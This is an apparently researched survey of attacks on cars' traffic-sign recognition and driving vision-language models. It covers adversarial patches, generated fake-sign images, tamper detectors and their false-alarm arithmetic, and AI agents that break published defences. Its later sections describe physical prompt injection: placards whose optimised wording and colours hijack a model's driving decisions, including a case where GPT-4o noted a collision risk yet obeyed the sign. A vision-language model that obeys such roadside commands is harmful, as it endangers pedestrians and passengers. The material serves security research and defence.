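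The success rate fell with distance even over that single metre, and a car has to read a sign from dozens of metres away. The researchers also cropped the photographs before classifying them, as Eykholt and colleagues had done in 2017. They used image-similarity formulas to judge how inconspicuous the ring was and did not ask drivers. The attack is therefore far from working on a road.

The patch's ring shape still makes it a problem for defenders. PatchCleanser and similar covering defences depend on one mask hiding the whole patch while leaving most of the object visible. Any rectangle large enough to hide a ring around a sign also hides the sign. To defend against edge patches, developers would need to anticipate the ring shape and use ring-shaped masks.

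### Pictures that only the car takes for signs

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DiffSign, an appearing attack that doesn't need a real sign, unlike an edge patch, which has to be placed on one. DiffSign uses an image generator to make a picture that people take for a logo or graffiti but that a sign recognition system classifies as a particular road sign. The picture could be on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van.

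In tests with printed pictures and research models, the attack succeeded 83.3% of the time on average. Fake speed limits succeeded at least 96.6% of the time in sun, under cloud and at night. The success rate for fake stop signs dropped from 85.4% in sunshine to 47.8% at night.

The pictures also transferred well between detectors, fooling eight of them 82.7% of the time on average in simulation. SIB, one of the attacks Wang and colleagues tried on production cars, fooled the detector it was built on in 98.6% of cases but the eight together in only 17%.

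Ma and colleagues then tested two production cars from leading brands on a sunny afternoon. They drove each car past the picture ten times in each scenario, with the picture in front of the car or off to the side, and moved the car away between runs to clear any earlier detection. In 97% of the runs, the display showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing sign that wasn't there.

This result differs sharply from the rooftop test, where nearly all the hiding attacks failed. It fits the formulas that Wang and colleagues derived for a car's whole approach to a sign, which predict that appearing attacks succeed more often than hiding attacks. Before this study, hardly any evidence from real cars supported that prediction. The sample is still small, with two cars and two types of sign. The researchers recorded what the display showed, not whether the cars slowed down, although in a simulator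 the fake stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs.

Of 121 participants, 21% thought the DiffSign picture contained a real stop sign or other target sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. 41% thought the picture showed something they might see in daily life, which is two to three times as many as for the older noisy designs but still a minority.

### The defence that removed the signs

Ma and colleagues ran their pictures through three of the patch defences from the benchmark. They also checked how many untouched signs the detector still found with each defence switched on, and published that figure for two of the three defences.

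| Defence | Fake signs accepted | Untouched signs still detected |
|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | 83% | 97% |
| SAC | 58% | not given |
| NutNet | 44% | 4% |

NutNet, which did best overall on pedestrians, blocked more than half the fake signs but also nearly all the real ones. With it running, the car would have been about eleven times as likely to accept a fake sign as a real one. Judged by the middle column alone, NutNet would rank first of the three.

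The researchers think NutNet had become too sensitive to anything that looks like a patch. Road signs look like patches. They are flat, bright, sharply outlined pictures that don't match their surroundings, because their designers wanted people to notice them. PAD's tendency to remove pedestrians in the printed tests may be a milder case of the same problem. A version of NutNet trained on street scenes with plenty of signs might do much better, but it would have to let through sign-like pictures, which are what DiffSign produces.

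ContraNet, a different kind of defence, checks whether an image's content matches the classifier's label. It caught the fakes without text but missed those with text, even when the text was illegible to people. Ma and colleagues still consider text the most promising feature to check. In a separate experiment, people relied mostly on the word to recognise a stop sign, while the models relied more on shape and colour. A recogniser that required legible text would force the attacker to write something people could also read, making the fake an ordinary counterfeit sign. Checking signs against a map could also help, since few main roads have a limit of 5 km/h.

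### Watching for longer

All the defences so far judge one picture at a time. A car has a hundred or so pictures of each sign and often more than one camera, and Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2026), in *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to use them. Their system takes synchronised video from a wide-angle and a long-range camera and processes it in four steps:

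1. It reduces the number of brightness levels and smooths the picture, to destroy fine patterns.
2. It makes the detector's scores less extreme.
3. For each frame, it keeps the output of whichever camera gives the less ambiguous answer.
4. It takes a weighted vote over five to seven frames, in which sharp, high-contrast frames count for more.

On 100 one-second clips with altered signs and traffic lights, the defence cut the attack success rate from 37.4% to 18.2%. When the attacker knew the defence, the rate fell from 42.1% to 26.4%. The researchers deserve credit for running this adaptive test and publishing a result that missed their target of below 20%.

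"Attack" has a broad meaning here, since many of the alterations imitate rain, glare, dirt and leaves. All the alterations in the main test were digital. A small check with printed signs covered 15 scenarios, which also involved rain, glare, dirt and obstructions but no computed stickers. The system tries to get the right answer but doesn't report whether anyone has interfered with the sign, so it is not strictly a tamper detector.

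The whole system improved average precision by 9.6 points, of which the vote contributed only about 2.8. Lengthening the vote from 7 frames to 30 added just half a point and increased the delay from about a quarter of a second to a full second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres.

Voting removes brief errors, such as those caused by a flash of glare, but not persistent ones, such as the almost unbroken misreading in one of the infrared videos by Zimmer and colleagues. Choosing between cameras has a similar weakness, because an attack that produces a confident wrong answer in one camera can override a correct but less confident answer from the other. It might be more useful to treat a disagreement between the two cameras as a warning than to resolve it.

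### Asking the network where it looked

Another idea is to examine how the network reached its answer. An explanation map highlights the parts of a picture that contributed most to a classification. It should highlight the lettering and outline of an untouched stop sign, but for a manipulated sign it might highlight a patch of background.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Explainable AI for Adversarial Attack Detection* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector of this type, NoiseCAM, on German road signs. NoiseCAM computes two maps, a coarse one that weights whole features and a fine one that weights single pixels. It subtracts the fine map from the coarse one and treats what remains as suspicious. The method had done well on large photographs.

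NoiseCAM did only slightly better than guessing on the signs. In a test with equal numbers of altered and unaltered pictures, it was right 51.8 to 52.9% of the time. In random pairs of one altered and one unaltered picture, it gave the altered one the higher suspicion score 52 to 53% of the time. Guessing gives 50% on both measures.

NoiseCAM caught 45.2% of the pictures with the faintest changes but only 32.3% of those with the largest, although stronger attacks should have been easier to spot. At the largest changes, the attack fooled the classifier more than 90% of the time.

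Pan and colleagues attribute much of this to the images, which were only 32 by 32 pixels and so gave the maps little detail. NoiseCAM's performance also varied a lot between signs. It was moderately good on the 60 km/h limit and the no-passing sign, but worse than guessing on the 20 km/h limit, roadworks and keep left. Higher resolution might help, but a distant sign is about this size in a car's camera image, and a warning would be most useful while the sign is still far away.

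A much simpler detector, which used only the classifier's confidence, did better. It gave the altered picture the higher suspicion score in 78 to 83% of pairs and caught more than 90% of the altered pictures. But its overall accuracy was only 57 to 67%, which implies that it also flagged more than half of the unaltered ones. The study used ordinary attacks that were not designed to evade the detectors, and an adaptive attacker can adjust the classifier's confidence, as Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020.

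### Attacks that take less skill

The history of tamper detectors suggests that an expert who studies a defence can usually get past it. The scarcity of experts has given defenders some protection in practice, but that protection is getting weaker.

Some attacks now need less information about the detector. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses only a detector's output scores to find the position, pattern and size of a patch by trial and error, enlarging the patch only when a smaller one stops making progress. It suppressed detection of the main object in 77.5% of images for YOLOv5, 89.7% for Faster R-CNN and 59.1% for YOLOS, a detector with a newer type of architecture. The targets were everyday objects, and each patch was made for one image. The paper gives inconsistent figures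 for the number of attempts this took with YOLOv5, with a median of 49 in the text and 1,079 in the results table. Either number is small for a computer. The method can't be applied directly to a production car, though, because the car doesn't display its detector's scores.

The other development is AI agents that do the expert's work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collected 51 working implementations of published defences for image classifiers and asked language models to break them. The agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and had to alter the images slightly so that the defended classifier would get them wrong. An attack succeeded if accuracy fell below half its original level. For comparison, the benchmark also included 24 other defences that researchers had rewritten as tidy exercises for students.

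In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the best agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 real defences, or 21%. In the published version, Claude Opus 4 broke 30%, and all the agents combined broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the student exercises.

Most of the agents' failures had little to do with the strength of the defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 defences into a form it could attack, and could compute usable gradients for 22. None of the agents in the first version broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of a programming library, because they kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. Messy code offers little protection, and models have become far better at programming since early 2025, so these percentages are probably well out of date. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised attacks on language models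 that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

The first version of the study reported that an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. If an agent can do for a few dollars what Tramèr and colleagues did by hand, that step in the arms race is no longer expensive for the attacker.

Developers can also run the same agents before publishing, and unlike attackers, they always have the code. A developer who reports robustness in 2026 without doing this has left out an easy test. None of this work has yet involved road signs or printed patches, for which an agent would still need someone to print the design, put it up and drive past it.

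### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose that, despite these difficulties, a detector caught 99% of tampered signs with a false alarm rate of 1%. No detector in this section comes close to that against an attacker who knows about it. Suppose also that one sign in a million has been tampered with, an illustrative figure since nobody has counted.

Among a million signs, the detector would almost certainly catch the one that had been tampered with. It would also raise false alarms at 1% of the other 999,999, or about 10,000 signs, so the chance that any particular alarm was genuine would be about 0.01%.

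For a driver who passes 100 signs a day, that means one false alarm every day and one tampered sign every 27 years.

Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% barely changes this, because it adds only one true alarm per hundred million signs. The false alarm rate matters far more, and it would have to fall to one in a million before half the alarms were genuine. To show that a detector was that good, a developer would have to test it on about three million untouched signs without a false alarm, but the German collection that Pan and colleagues used has only about 52,000 images in all.

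The false-alarm rate also has to be measured per sign rather than per frame. If a detector makes independent errors in 1% of frames and the car takes 100 frames of each sign, 63% of untouched signs will trigger at least one false alarm.

How a car can respond to such a detector depends on the consequences of a false alarm. Braking is not an option, and neither is ignoring the flagged sign, because the car would then disregard 10,000 genuine signs for each fake one. If a dashboard chime sounded once a day, drivers would learn to ignore it or switch it off.

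The car could still respond to a flagged sign in ways that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse. It could compare the sign with its map, or wait for the driver to confirm the new limit before changing its set speed. It could also run a slower, more thorough check on the 1% of signs that the fast detector flags. PatchCleanser is too slow for every frame, but fast enough for a few frames of each flagged sign.

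Cars could also pool their alarms. Suppose 20 cars pass a sign and the system reports it only if at least five raise an alarm. If each car errs independently 1% of the time, false reports drop from 10,000 per million signs to between one and two. Real errors are not independent, since mud on a sign affects every car that passes. But a road crew that finds mud, a bent plate or an overgrown hedge would still have something to fix. Pooling would not protect the first few cars past a new sticker, or a single car that somebody targets with an infrared lamp.

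## 2025 and 2026: written signs that give orders to vision-language models

Stickers, projections and infrared light make a car's software misread its surroundings. A car that can read sentences may also read a sign correctly and obey it, even though whoever put it up had no right to direct traffic.

An ordinary sign classifier can't make this mistake because it only picks a label from a fixed list. A vision-language model takes in images and text and answers in text, so it can use a handwritten detour notice or a parking sign with several exceptions. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vanhoucke gave the example of a model that works out whether a car may park in a spot at four o'clock on a Wednesday. Developers want this ability because no list of labels covers everything people write at the roadside.

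### Why a sign can work as a command

The developer gives the model a written prompt that describes its task, such as choosing the car's next action. The model converts the prompt and the camera pictures into the same kind of numbers and computes its answer from both. Nothing in those numbers reliably marks which words came from the developer and which from a placard. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for commands hidden in material that a model is only supposed to examine, and the best-known cases involve chatbots.

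*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes three street scenes that contain the same instruction to turn right. In one, the instruction guides traffic around a roadblock. In another, it is part of a parking sign unrelated to the car's journey. In the third, an attacker has put it up to send the car off a cliff. The car should obey only the roadblock sign, but it can't identify that sign from the wording alone.

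Most adversarial patches look like noise to people, and a good counterfeit speed limit sign fools drivers as well as cars. Anyone can read a written command, but a driver who sees a placard telling traffic to drive through a crossing full of pedestrians will take it for a joke or a slogan. The attacker therefore doesn't need to disguise the command, and a detector that looks for strange textures will miss it because the lettering is clean.

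### Choosing the words and the colours

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, studied how well such signs work when somebody optimises them. The name stands for command hijacking against embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a machine such as a car or a drone. Their program looks for the wording w and the appearance v that maximise

the number of pictures i for which f(prompt, picture i with sign (w, v)) = the answer the attacker wants,

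where f is the vision-language model. Because the sum runs over many pictures, the result is one sign that works in different scenes, much as expectation over transformation produces one patch that works from different angles.

There are too many possible phrases to try them all, so the search has two stages. In the first, another language model proposes phrases and uses the target's responses to rule out those that fail, leaving a short list. In the second, a statistical search tries combinations of phrase and colour, concentrating on the most successful ones.

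The attack is black-box, but the attacker must be able to submit pictures to the model and must know its task and the developer's prompt. Burbano and colleagues argue that this information often appears in product documentation or leaks.

The driving test used DriveLM, a research system that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about six camera views and derives an action from the answers. The test images were photographs of real streets with the signs inserted digitally. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 81.8% of cases on the photographs used in the search and 81.9% on new ones. SceneTAP, an earlier method that designs a separate sign for each picture, reached 55.7%.

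The researchers also printed signs for tests with a small robotic car in a university corridor. Another robot blocked the car's path, so the right answer was to stop. The sign was either on that robot or beside it. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Test | Model | Without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| New street photographs | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
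| New street photographs | InternVL2.5 | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robot, sign on the obstacle | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot, sign beside the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robot, sign beside the obstacle | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL2.5, a smaller model that anyone can download, gave the attacker's answer a third of the time on the street photographs even without the sign, and the sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points.

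Wording mattered more than appearance. In a simulated emergency landing, signs meant to lure a drone onto a crowded roof misled GPT-4o 6.3% of the time when they used SceneTAP's wording in optimised colours. Better wording in plain colours raised this to 25.5%, and optimising both raised it to 72.8%. The researchers can't fully explain why colour makes such a difference. "It's a black box," said Alvaro Cardenas, one of the project's leaders, in UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*.

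### How far this is from a car on the road

The 81.8% figure comes from general-purpose models, not trained for driving, answering questions about still photographs. The test involved no moving car. The researchers made separate signs for GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, so the results don't show whether a sign made for one model works on another. The driving and drone test sets together had only just over a hundred images.

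A real car would also query the model repeatedly. As with hiding attacks, a sign that has to work every time would succeed less often than its rate on single pictures suggests. A sign that works on 82% of decisions would work on ten independent decisions in a row only 14% of the time, though the real figure is probably higher because the same sign stays in view. Even one wrong answer could start the car moving, but a correct one half a second later might stop it again. The closest thing to a test of a full approach used a drone in a flight simulator, which landed on an obstructed roof in 92% of runs with the sign and never without it.

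These models are old now, but newer ones still have the weakness. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested commands hidden in images, though not in driving. The commands succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and 85% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Which vehicles use language models

Waymo's driverless taxis come closest to having such a model on the road. Their software includes a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the model can prompt the car to take another route even if the lane is clear. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the model's output as "hints", because it is too slow for real-time control and poor at judging space. The car also has a detailed map and a faster network that combines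 cameras, lidar and radar. A separate system checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law.

The Chinese carmaker XPeng removed the step in which its driving model described the scene in words, so its second-generation system goes directly from images to actions (Electrek, 2025). *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (Aya, 2026) dates the full release to 22 September 2026. This design leaves no written plan for a sign to hijack, although a network trained on driving videos may still have learned to respond to words.

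XPeng has since brought language back at a higher level, in an assistant that, according to the Chinese technology site Leikeji, combines the driving model with a vision-language model and breaks spoken requests into tasks. *XPENG unveils Turing embodied intelligence architecture, advancing AI across vehicles and robots* (Monika, 2026) describes a design in which one layer interprets goals and plans, another chooses actions and a third handles real-time control. It is unclear whether roadside text can influence the planning layer. The question is more pressing for XPeng's robotaxis, which have begun carrying passengers in trials with no safety driver at the wheel.

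NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presents Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model that looks more like CHAI's target. It takes camera video and written navigation instructions, writes out its reasoning when a situation calls for it, and plans a path within 160 to 190 milliseconds. The model is meant for developers, but attackers can also download it and run tests on it, though a carmaker would probably retrain the model before using it.

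Mercedes-Benz plans to use Alpamayo software alongside NVIDIA's Halos safety system in future Level 4 cars, which drive themselves within set limits (Zurvas, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines*). According to NVIDIA, the current Mercedes CLA already runs a neural network that drives the car in parallel with conventional safety software that limits what the network can do.

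### Filtering the text

The simplest defence is to tell the model to ignore written instructions in the scene, or to blank them out before the image is passed to the model. But a car has to follow written instructions such as stop signs and the boards that road workers hold up.

Chang and colleagues measured this drawback with an image-editing assistant built on GPT-4o. They put misleading commands into some pictures and legitimate notices, such as copyright warnings, into others. They counted an instruction as followed if the assistant's plan ended up closer to that instruction than to the user's request. The table shows the results for one of the stronger phrasings.

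| Defence | Misleading text followed | Helpful text followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 53.3% |
| Text-recognition software extracts the text | 2.0% | 29.0% |
| The model transcribes the text | 6.0% | 74.3% |
| A filter removes all embedded instructions | 0% | 0% |
| Separate steps to observe and judge | 0.7% | 86.0% |

The filter gets a perfect score on attack success, the usual measure, but is useless for driving. NutNet had the same fault, blocking nearly all real road signs along with the fake ones.

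*Devil in the Lens* (2026) proposes a more selective filter for wearable devices, which scores how suspicious each piece of text is and blurs only the high-risk parts. This is better suited to a street full of harmless writing, but it works only if the scores are accurate. *Repeat-After-Me* tested three simple defences: telling the model to treat the image as data, blurring the image, and filtering its text. None brought the attack success rate close to zero on all three models, even though the attacks weren't adapted to the defences.

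Defences that mask parts of the image, such as PatchCleanser, don't carry over well either. They rely on the right answer still being recoverable when part of the image is hidden. The car should use the masked view if the mask hides a false command and the unmasked view if it hides a real "road closed" board, but masking provides no way to distinguish the two cases.

### Separating the sign from the order

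The last row of the table shows Chang and colleagues' own defence, which calls the model three times. In the first call, the model lists every instruction or symbol in the picture. In the second, it compares the list with the user's request and with safety rules, and classifies the text as either a legitimate constraint or an attempt to take over. In the third, it makes the plan. Across the models and tasks they tested, misleading text succeeded about 2.5% of the time on average, and most models still followed more than 95% of the helpful text.

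These figures come from image editing and household robots. For driving, there are only illustrative cases. In one edited street scene, the unprotected model followed an advertisement's instruction to turn, and in another it drove past a "road closed" sign. The three-step version got both right.

The second call is an obvious target. If it accepts a sign as legitimate, the third call drops the user's request and follows only the sign, so a malicious sign that passes gains more control than it would have had without the defence. Chang and colleagues argue that an attacker now has to fool two steps at once, but the attackers who beat the tamper detectors of 2017 did the same with little extra effort. The researchers report no tests with signs designed to fool the second call.

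Even at Alpamayo's speed, three calls would also take about half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels roughly 7 metres. That delay is acceptable for a slow advisory model like Waymo's but awkward for one that steers.

### Checking the action instead

A system that checks planned actions doesn't need to determine whether a sign is genuine. If a placard causes the language model to plan a path through an occupied crossing, lidar still detects the pedestrians, and the checker rejects the path. The attacker would also have to fool the lidar, which takes a different method. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation (2026)* tests a weaker variant for robots, in which the same model reviews its own plan in a fresh call. That call includes the same image, so the sign can influence the review too.

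Fixed rules stop dangerous actions but allow unwanted ones, such as turning into a legal side street or pulling over for no reason. These are usually a nuisance, but they are worse if someone is waiting there. Rules that depend on local traffic law also need a trustworthy source for that law, which a map can also provide. Waymo's description of its checker gives no results for written commands, so any judgment of how well it handles them has to rest on its design.

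### Does better reasoning help?

Models that read text better seem to be more vulnerable to these signs. CHAI's signs misled GPT-4o more often than InternVL2.5, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o's superior text recognition. GPT-4o could be misled even when it explained its decisions. In the corridor, it wrote that the robot could collide with something if it moved forward, then told the robot to move forward because the sign suggested that this was safe.

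Attacks can also target the reasoning process itself. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems (2026)* describes text in a scene that makes a robot's model reason for too long. A car at 50 km/h would travel about 28 metres during a two-second delay.

Step-by-step reasoning may, however, weaken older attacks. When Burbano and colleagues tried a conventional patch in the drone-landing task, it succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the picture, and only 40% of the time when it covered 64%. They tested the patch on a different model, LLaVA, so the results are only roughly comparable with those for their signs.

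Chang and colleagues come closest to an answer by testing each step separately. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed each kind of text.

| Steps added | Gemini, misleading | Gemini, helpful | Claude, misleading | Claude, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 45.3% | 11.5% | 9.3% |
| Observe only | 36.0% | 52.0% | 29.1% | 28.3% |
| Judge only | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
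| Observe and judge | 0.7% | 100% | 3.3% | 98.0% |

Asking Gemini only to list the text made it follow misleading commands more than six times as often, but useful ones only slightly more often. Asking it to judge the text without listing it first made it ignore nearly all commands. Gemini handled both kinds of command well only when asked to list the text and then judge it. GPT-4o, however, became somewhat safer when asked only to list the text. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) warns that a fix for one model may fail on another.

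A model that reads signs better is easier to hijack if it doesn't check who is entitled to give the order. Checking can make it much harder to hijack, but the image may not show whether a sign is legitimate. A careful driver can't always tell a genuine temporary sign from a well-made forgery, and the same forgeries would fool a model that reasoned just as carefully.

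## What pranksters, criminals and campaigners have done, up to December 2026

In September 2026, a forged 70 km/h sign misled human drivers on a road in Haldensleben, a German town near Magdeburg, where the limit was 50. A mobile speed camera a little farther on was enforcing the real limit and caught nearly 400 drivers between 4 and 6 September, according to Avto-magazin's *Radar ujel skoraj 400 voznikov* (2026). The town dropped every case.

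The sign stood on Magdeburger Straße, the main road into town, which runs past industrial sites and petrol stations, so a limit of 70 seemed reasonable. Auto24's *Идеальный подлог* (2026), which draws on the German broadcaster MDR, reports that the forger used the same materials as official signs. il Giornale's *Autovelox, cambia il cartello con l’indicatore di velocità* (2026) describes the sign as a crude construction of a pipe, a base and a disc, but many genuine signs consist of little more.

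Accounts differ on whether the forger added a sign or swapped one. *En Allemagne, un faux panneau fait annuler 400 verbalisations* (24matins, 2026) and *Un faux panneau 70 km/h fait flasher plusieurs centaines d'automobilistes* (Pujol, 2026) both report that the fake 70 sign replaced a genuine 50. Avto-magazin and Auto24 describe a new sign on its own post. An added sign seems more likely, because in German towns a limit of 50 applies from the town's name sign onwards and often has no sign of its own.

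Drivers complained to the town for weeks that they had seen a 70 sign. German rules allow drivers to rely on a sign that looks credible and stands where signs normally do. The town couldn't establish when the fake sign went up, so it couldn't tell which drivers had passed the camera before then. It also let off drivers who had exceeded 70, even though they had broken both limits. If the average fine had been €50, an invented figure, the fake sign would have cost the town about €20,000.

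None of these reports mentions driver assistance, but a car's camera would very probably have read the sign as 70 because it looked genuine. The European rule gives roadside signs priority, so even a car with the correct limit in its map might have displayed 70. The best clue was that the sign did not belong there, which a car can learn only from a map or another record of official signs.

### Stickers that nobody aimed at a car

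Cars also misread things that nobody designed to fool them. Ground News' *Stickers to Blame* summarises a report in the Braunschweiger Zeitung, a regional newspaper, about a speed-camera trailer in the German town of Helmstedt. The trailer has a sticker showing its own maximum road speed, 80 km/h. Some cars apparently misread this as the speed limit and accelerated in front of the camera.

The summary gives no car models or numbers, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it fits Kia's warning that signs attached to other vehicles can confuse its system. The sticker had the same effect as an appearing attack, though nobody intended one. Anyone who wanted to cause the same error would not have needed to compute a pattern.

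In Bad Freienwalde, a town north-east of Berlin, people have covered road signs and lampposts with colourful stickers. MOZ's *Sticker in Bad Freienwalde* (2026) describes a close race between them and the municipal workers who clean up. Nothing suggests that the stickers target cars, but they would make a sticker computed to fool a vision system hard to notice, and they could trigger false alarms in a tamper detector. Cleaning the signs helps with both problems and also helps human drivers.

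### Taking a sign away

The best-known prosecution for tampering with a sign did not involve machine vision. Near Tampa, Florida, in 1996, a truck hit a car at a junction where the stop sign was down, killing three teenagers in the car. In 1997 a jury convicted three young people of manslaughter for removing the sign, and each was sentenced to 15 years in prison. An appeals court overturned the convictions in 2001, so the case is stronger evidence of the danger of a missing sign than of who removed it.

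For someone who wants to cause a crash, removing a stop sign is easier and more dangerous than adding a sticker that fools only sign recognition. A missing sign endangers every driver who doesn't know the junction, whatever car they drive, while an attentive driver can still read a sign with a sticker on it and stop. Removing the sign also leaves a bare post, which other drivers and road crews may notice.

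### Cones on robotaxis

Campaigners have stopped driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, which takes even less skill. In July 2023, members of a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel did this to cars run by Waymo and Cruise. Each car stayed where it was until somebody removed the cone. The group opposed an expansion of robotaxi services that state regulators were about to vote on, and it published videos of the stranded cars. Waymo called the action vandalism. The regulators approved the expansion in August.

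When the cone was placed on the car's bonnet, the software registered that something was wrong and stopped the car as a precaution, which was what the protesters wanted. The cone didn't have to make the software misread anything, so a more accurate classifier would not have helped. The manufacturer could have programmed the car to keep driving with an object on its bonnet, but that would be dangerous if the object were a person.

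A tamper detector that makes a car stop would have the same weakness.

Others have used plain force. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown set a Waymo car on fire.

### What each kind of attacker wants

A computed attack is distinctive because it makes a machine fail while people notice little or nothing. How useful this is depends on the attacker's motive.

| Motive | What the attacker wants | Plain method | What a computed attack would add |
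|---|---|---|---|
| Mischief | A visible reaction | A false or missing sign | Little, unless the prank is aimed at the cars themselves |
| Protest | Publicity | Openly blocking a vehicle | Little, since an invisible protest attracts no attention |
| Avoiding fines | No record, and no police stop | A covered, altered or false plate | A plate that still looks normal to a police officer |
| Fraud | A bill or record in someone else's name | A copy of another car's plate | Little, since the camera reads the copy correctly |
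| Targeted harm | One victim and no evidence | Removing or replacing a sign | A choice of victim, and less to find afterwards |

Attackers have little reason to prefer a computed attack unless they have the last of these motives or want to avoid fines. People who want to seriously harm one person also have many other ways to do it, most of them more reliable than attacking a car's software.

### The case that real attackers don't need this

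*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* bases its argument about the bag over the stop sign partly on effort. A computed sticker takes expertise and may not work on the car's software, whereas knocking the sign over works in any light and from any angle. An attacker could also cover the sign with a picture of a different one, which is close to what happened in Haldensleben. The researchers looked for a real product or service that someone could attack only with a change people can't detect, and found no convincing example.

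*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) adds that a real attacker has to beat a whole system, usually without seeing inside the model. That makes computed attacks harder than laboratory results suggest. The tests on production cars, where very few stickers worked, support this. The paper also notes that a real attacker can make noticeable changes, which allows a wider range of cruder methods. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also finds that attackers have other options, and considers it unclear how the standard laboratory assumptions apply to vision systems in use.

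The most systematic check of actual cases, *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), examined eight supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning, mostly from a public collection kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. To count as real, an attack had to happen outside academia, against an organisation that didn't want it, and with harmful intent.

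Most of the eight failed this test. Three were academic demonstrations that copied a translation system, defeated face recognition with a patterned sticker on a hat, and fooled a voice-recognition system. Another three were security weaknesses that outsiders found and reported, with no confirmed criminal use. In one of the remaining two, Google gathered evidence that Microsoft's Bing was copying its search results, which Microsoft denied. Neither side needed machine learning.

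In the other case, fraudsters in China stole photographs of people's faces, animated them with deepfake software and used them to pass a face-recognition check at a government tax office. They then submitted false invoices worth $77 million. This was an attack on a vision system for profit, but the fraudsters used a convincing copy of the right face, as a driver might use a copied number plate, rather than a pattern computed to make the system misread a face.

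None of the eight cases involved a road sign. The hat is the closest to a sticker. According to the study, a conspicuous pattern shows any human observer that the wearer is trying to hide from something, so it may attract more scrutiny than the wearer's face would have. This applies to vehicles too.

Other security researchers have reached a similar conclusion. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who summed up their view as "Real attackers don't compute gradients" and could not identify any attacker who did. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated the point in May 2026 and reported the view that the most practical attacks are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model.

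Both papers are about software that detects intruders on computer networks. An outsider can rarely test an attack on such software in private, whereas a car's owner can privately test one on the car, so computed attacks are more feasible on the road than these papers imply. Still, McAfee's researchers started with computed stickers and ended up using a strip of black tape.

### What could change the calculation

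The reply to this argument is that computed attacks have three advantages over covering a sign with a bag or sawing it down. The first is time, and *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* concedes that a less noticeable attack may last longer before anyone finds it and is easier to deny.

A sticker that fools few cars could affect more of them than a bag over the whole sign if it stays up longer. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1,000 cars a day pass a stop sign. If a road crew removes the bag after one day, it affects 1,000 cars. A sticker that fools only 2% of cars, but stays for 100 days because people take it for graffiti, affects 2,000.

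The comparison overstates the sticker's effect, because attentive drivers in those 2,000 cars would still stop. The value of a lasting, inconspicuous attack therefore depends on how many cars have no human driver, and that number is growing. But driverless taxis such as Waymo's also have maps and other sensors, so a 2% success rate could be much too high an estimate for them.

The second advantage is selectivity. A missing sign affects every driver who passes, whereas the infrared displays and lamps that researchers have built could affect one chosen car in poor light and leave no trace on the sign. This suits an attacker who wants to harm one person and make it look like an accident. But the victim has to be in a vulnerable car and not watching the road, and the attacker needs equipment near the scene.

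Cars of the same model often run the same software, so a pattern that fools one may fool thousands, and people can share the design as a file. Somebody still has to print each copy and put it up, which limits the damage compared with a computer virus. Showing the pattern on digital billboards would remove this limit, and Nassi and colleagues have already made a Tesla stop by displaying a stop sign on a screen.

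Despite its title, *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* predicts that computed attacks will eventually become the easiest option for attackers, as companies fix the weaknesses that are easier to exploit. It considers the risk highest for governments, banks, and companies whose models end up in other companies' products. Suppliers of sign-recognition cameras belong in the last group, because one supplier's software can be in many brands of car.

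This prediction is hard to apply to roads, because a software company can close off an easy route into its network, but no carmaker can stop people from removing signs. As long as people can take down a sign with a spanner, a computed attack is only worth using if it does something that removing the sign doesn't. Neither method would do much against a car with a complete map of permanent signs.

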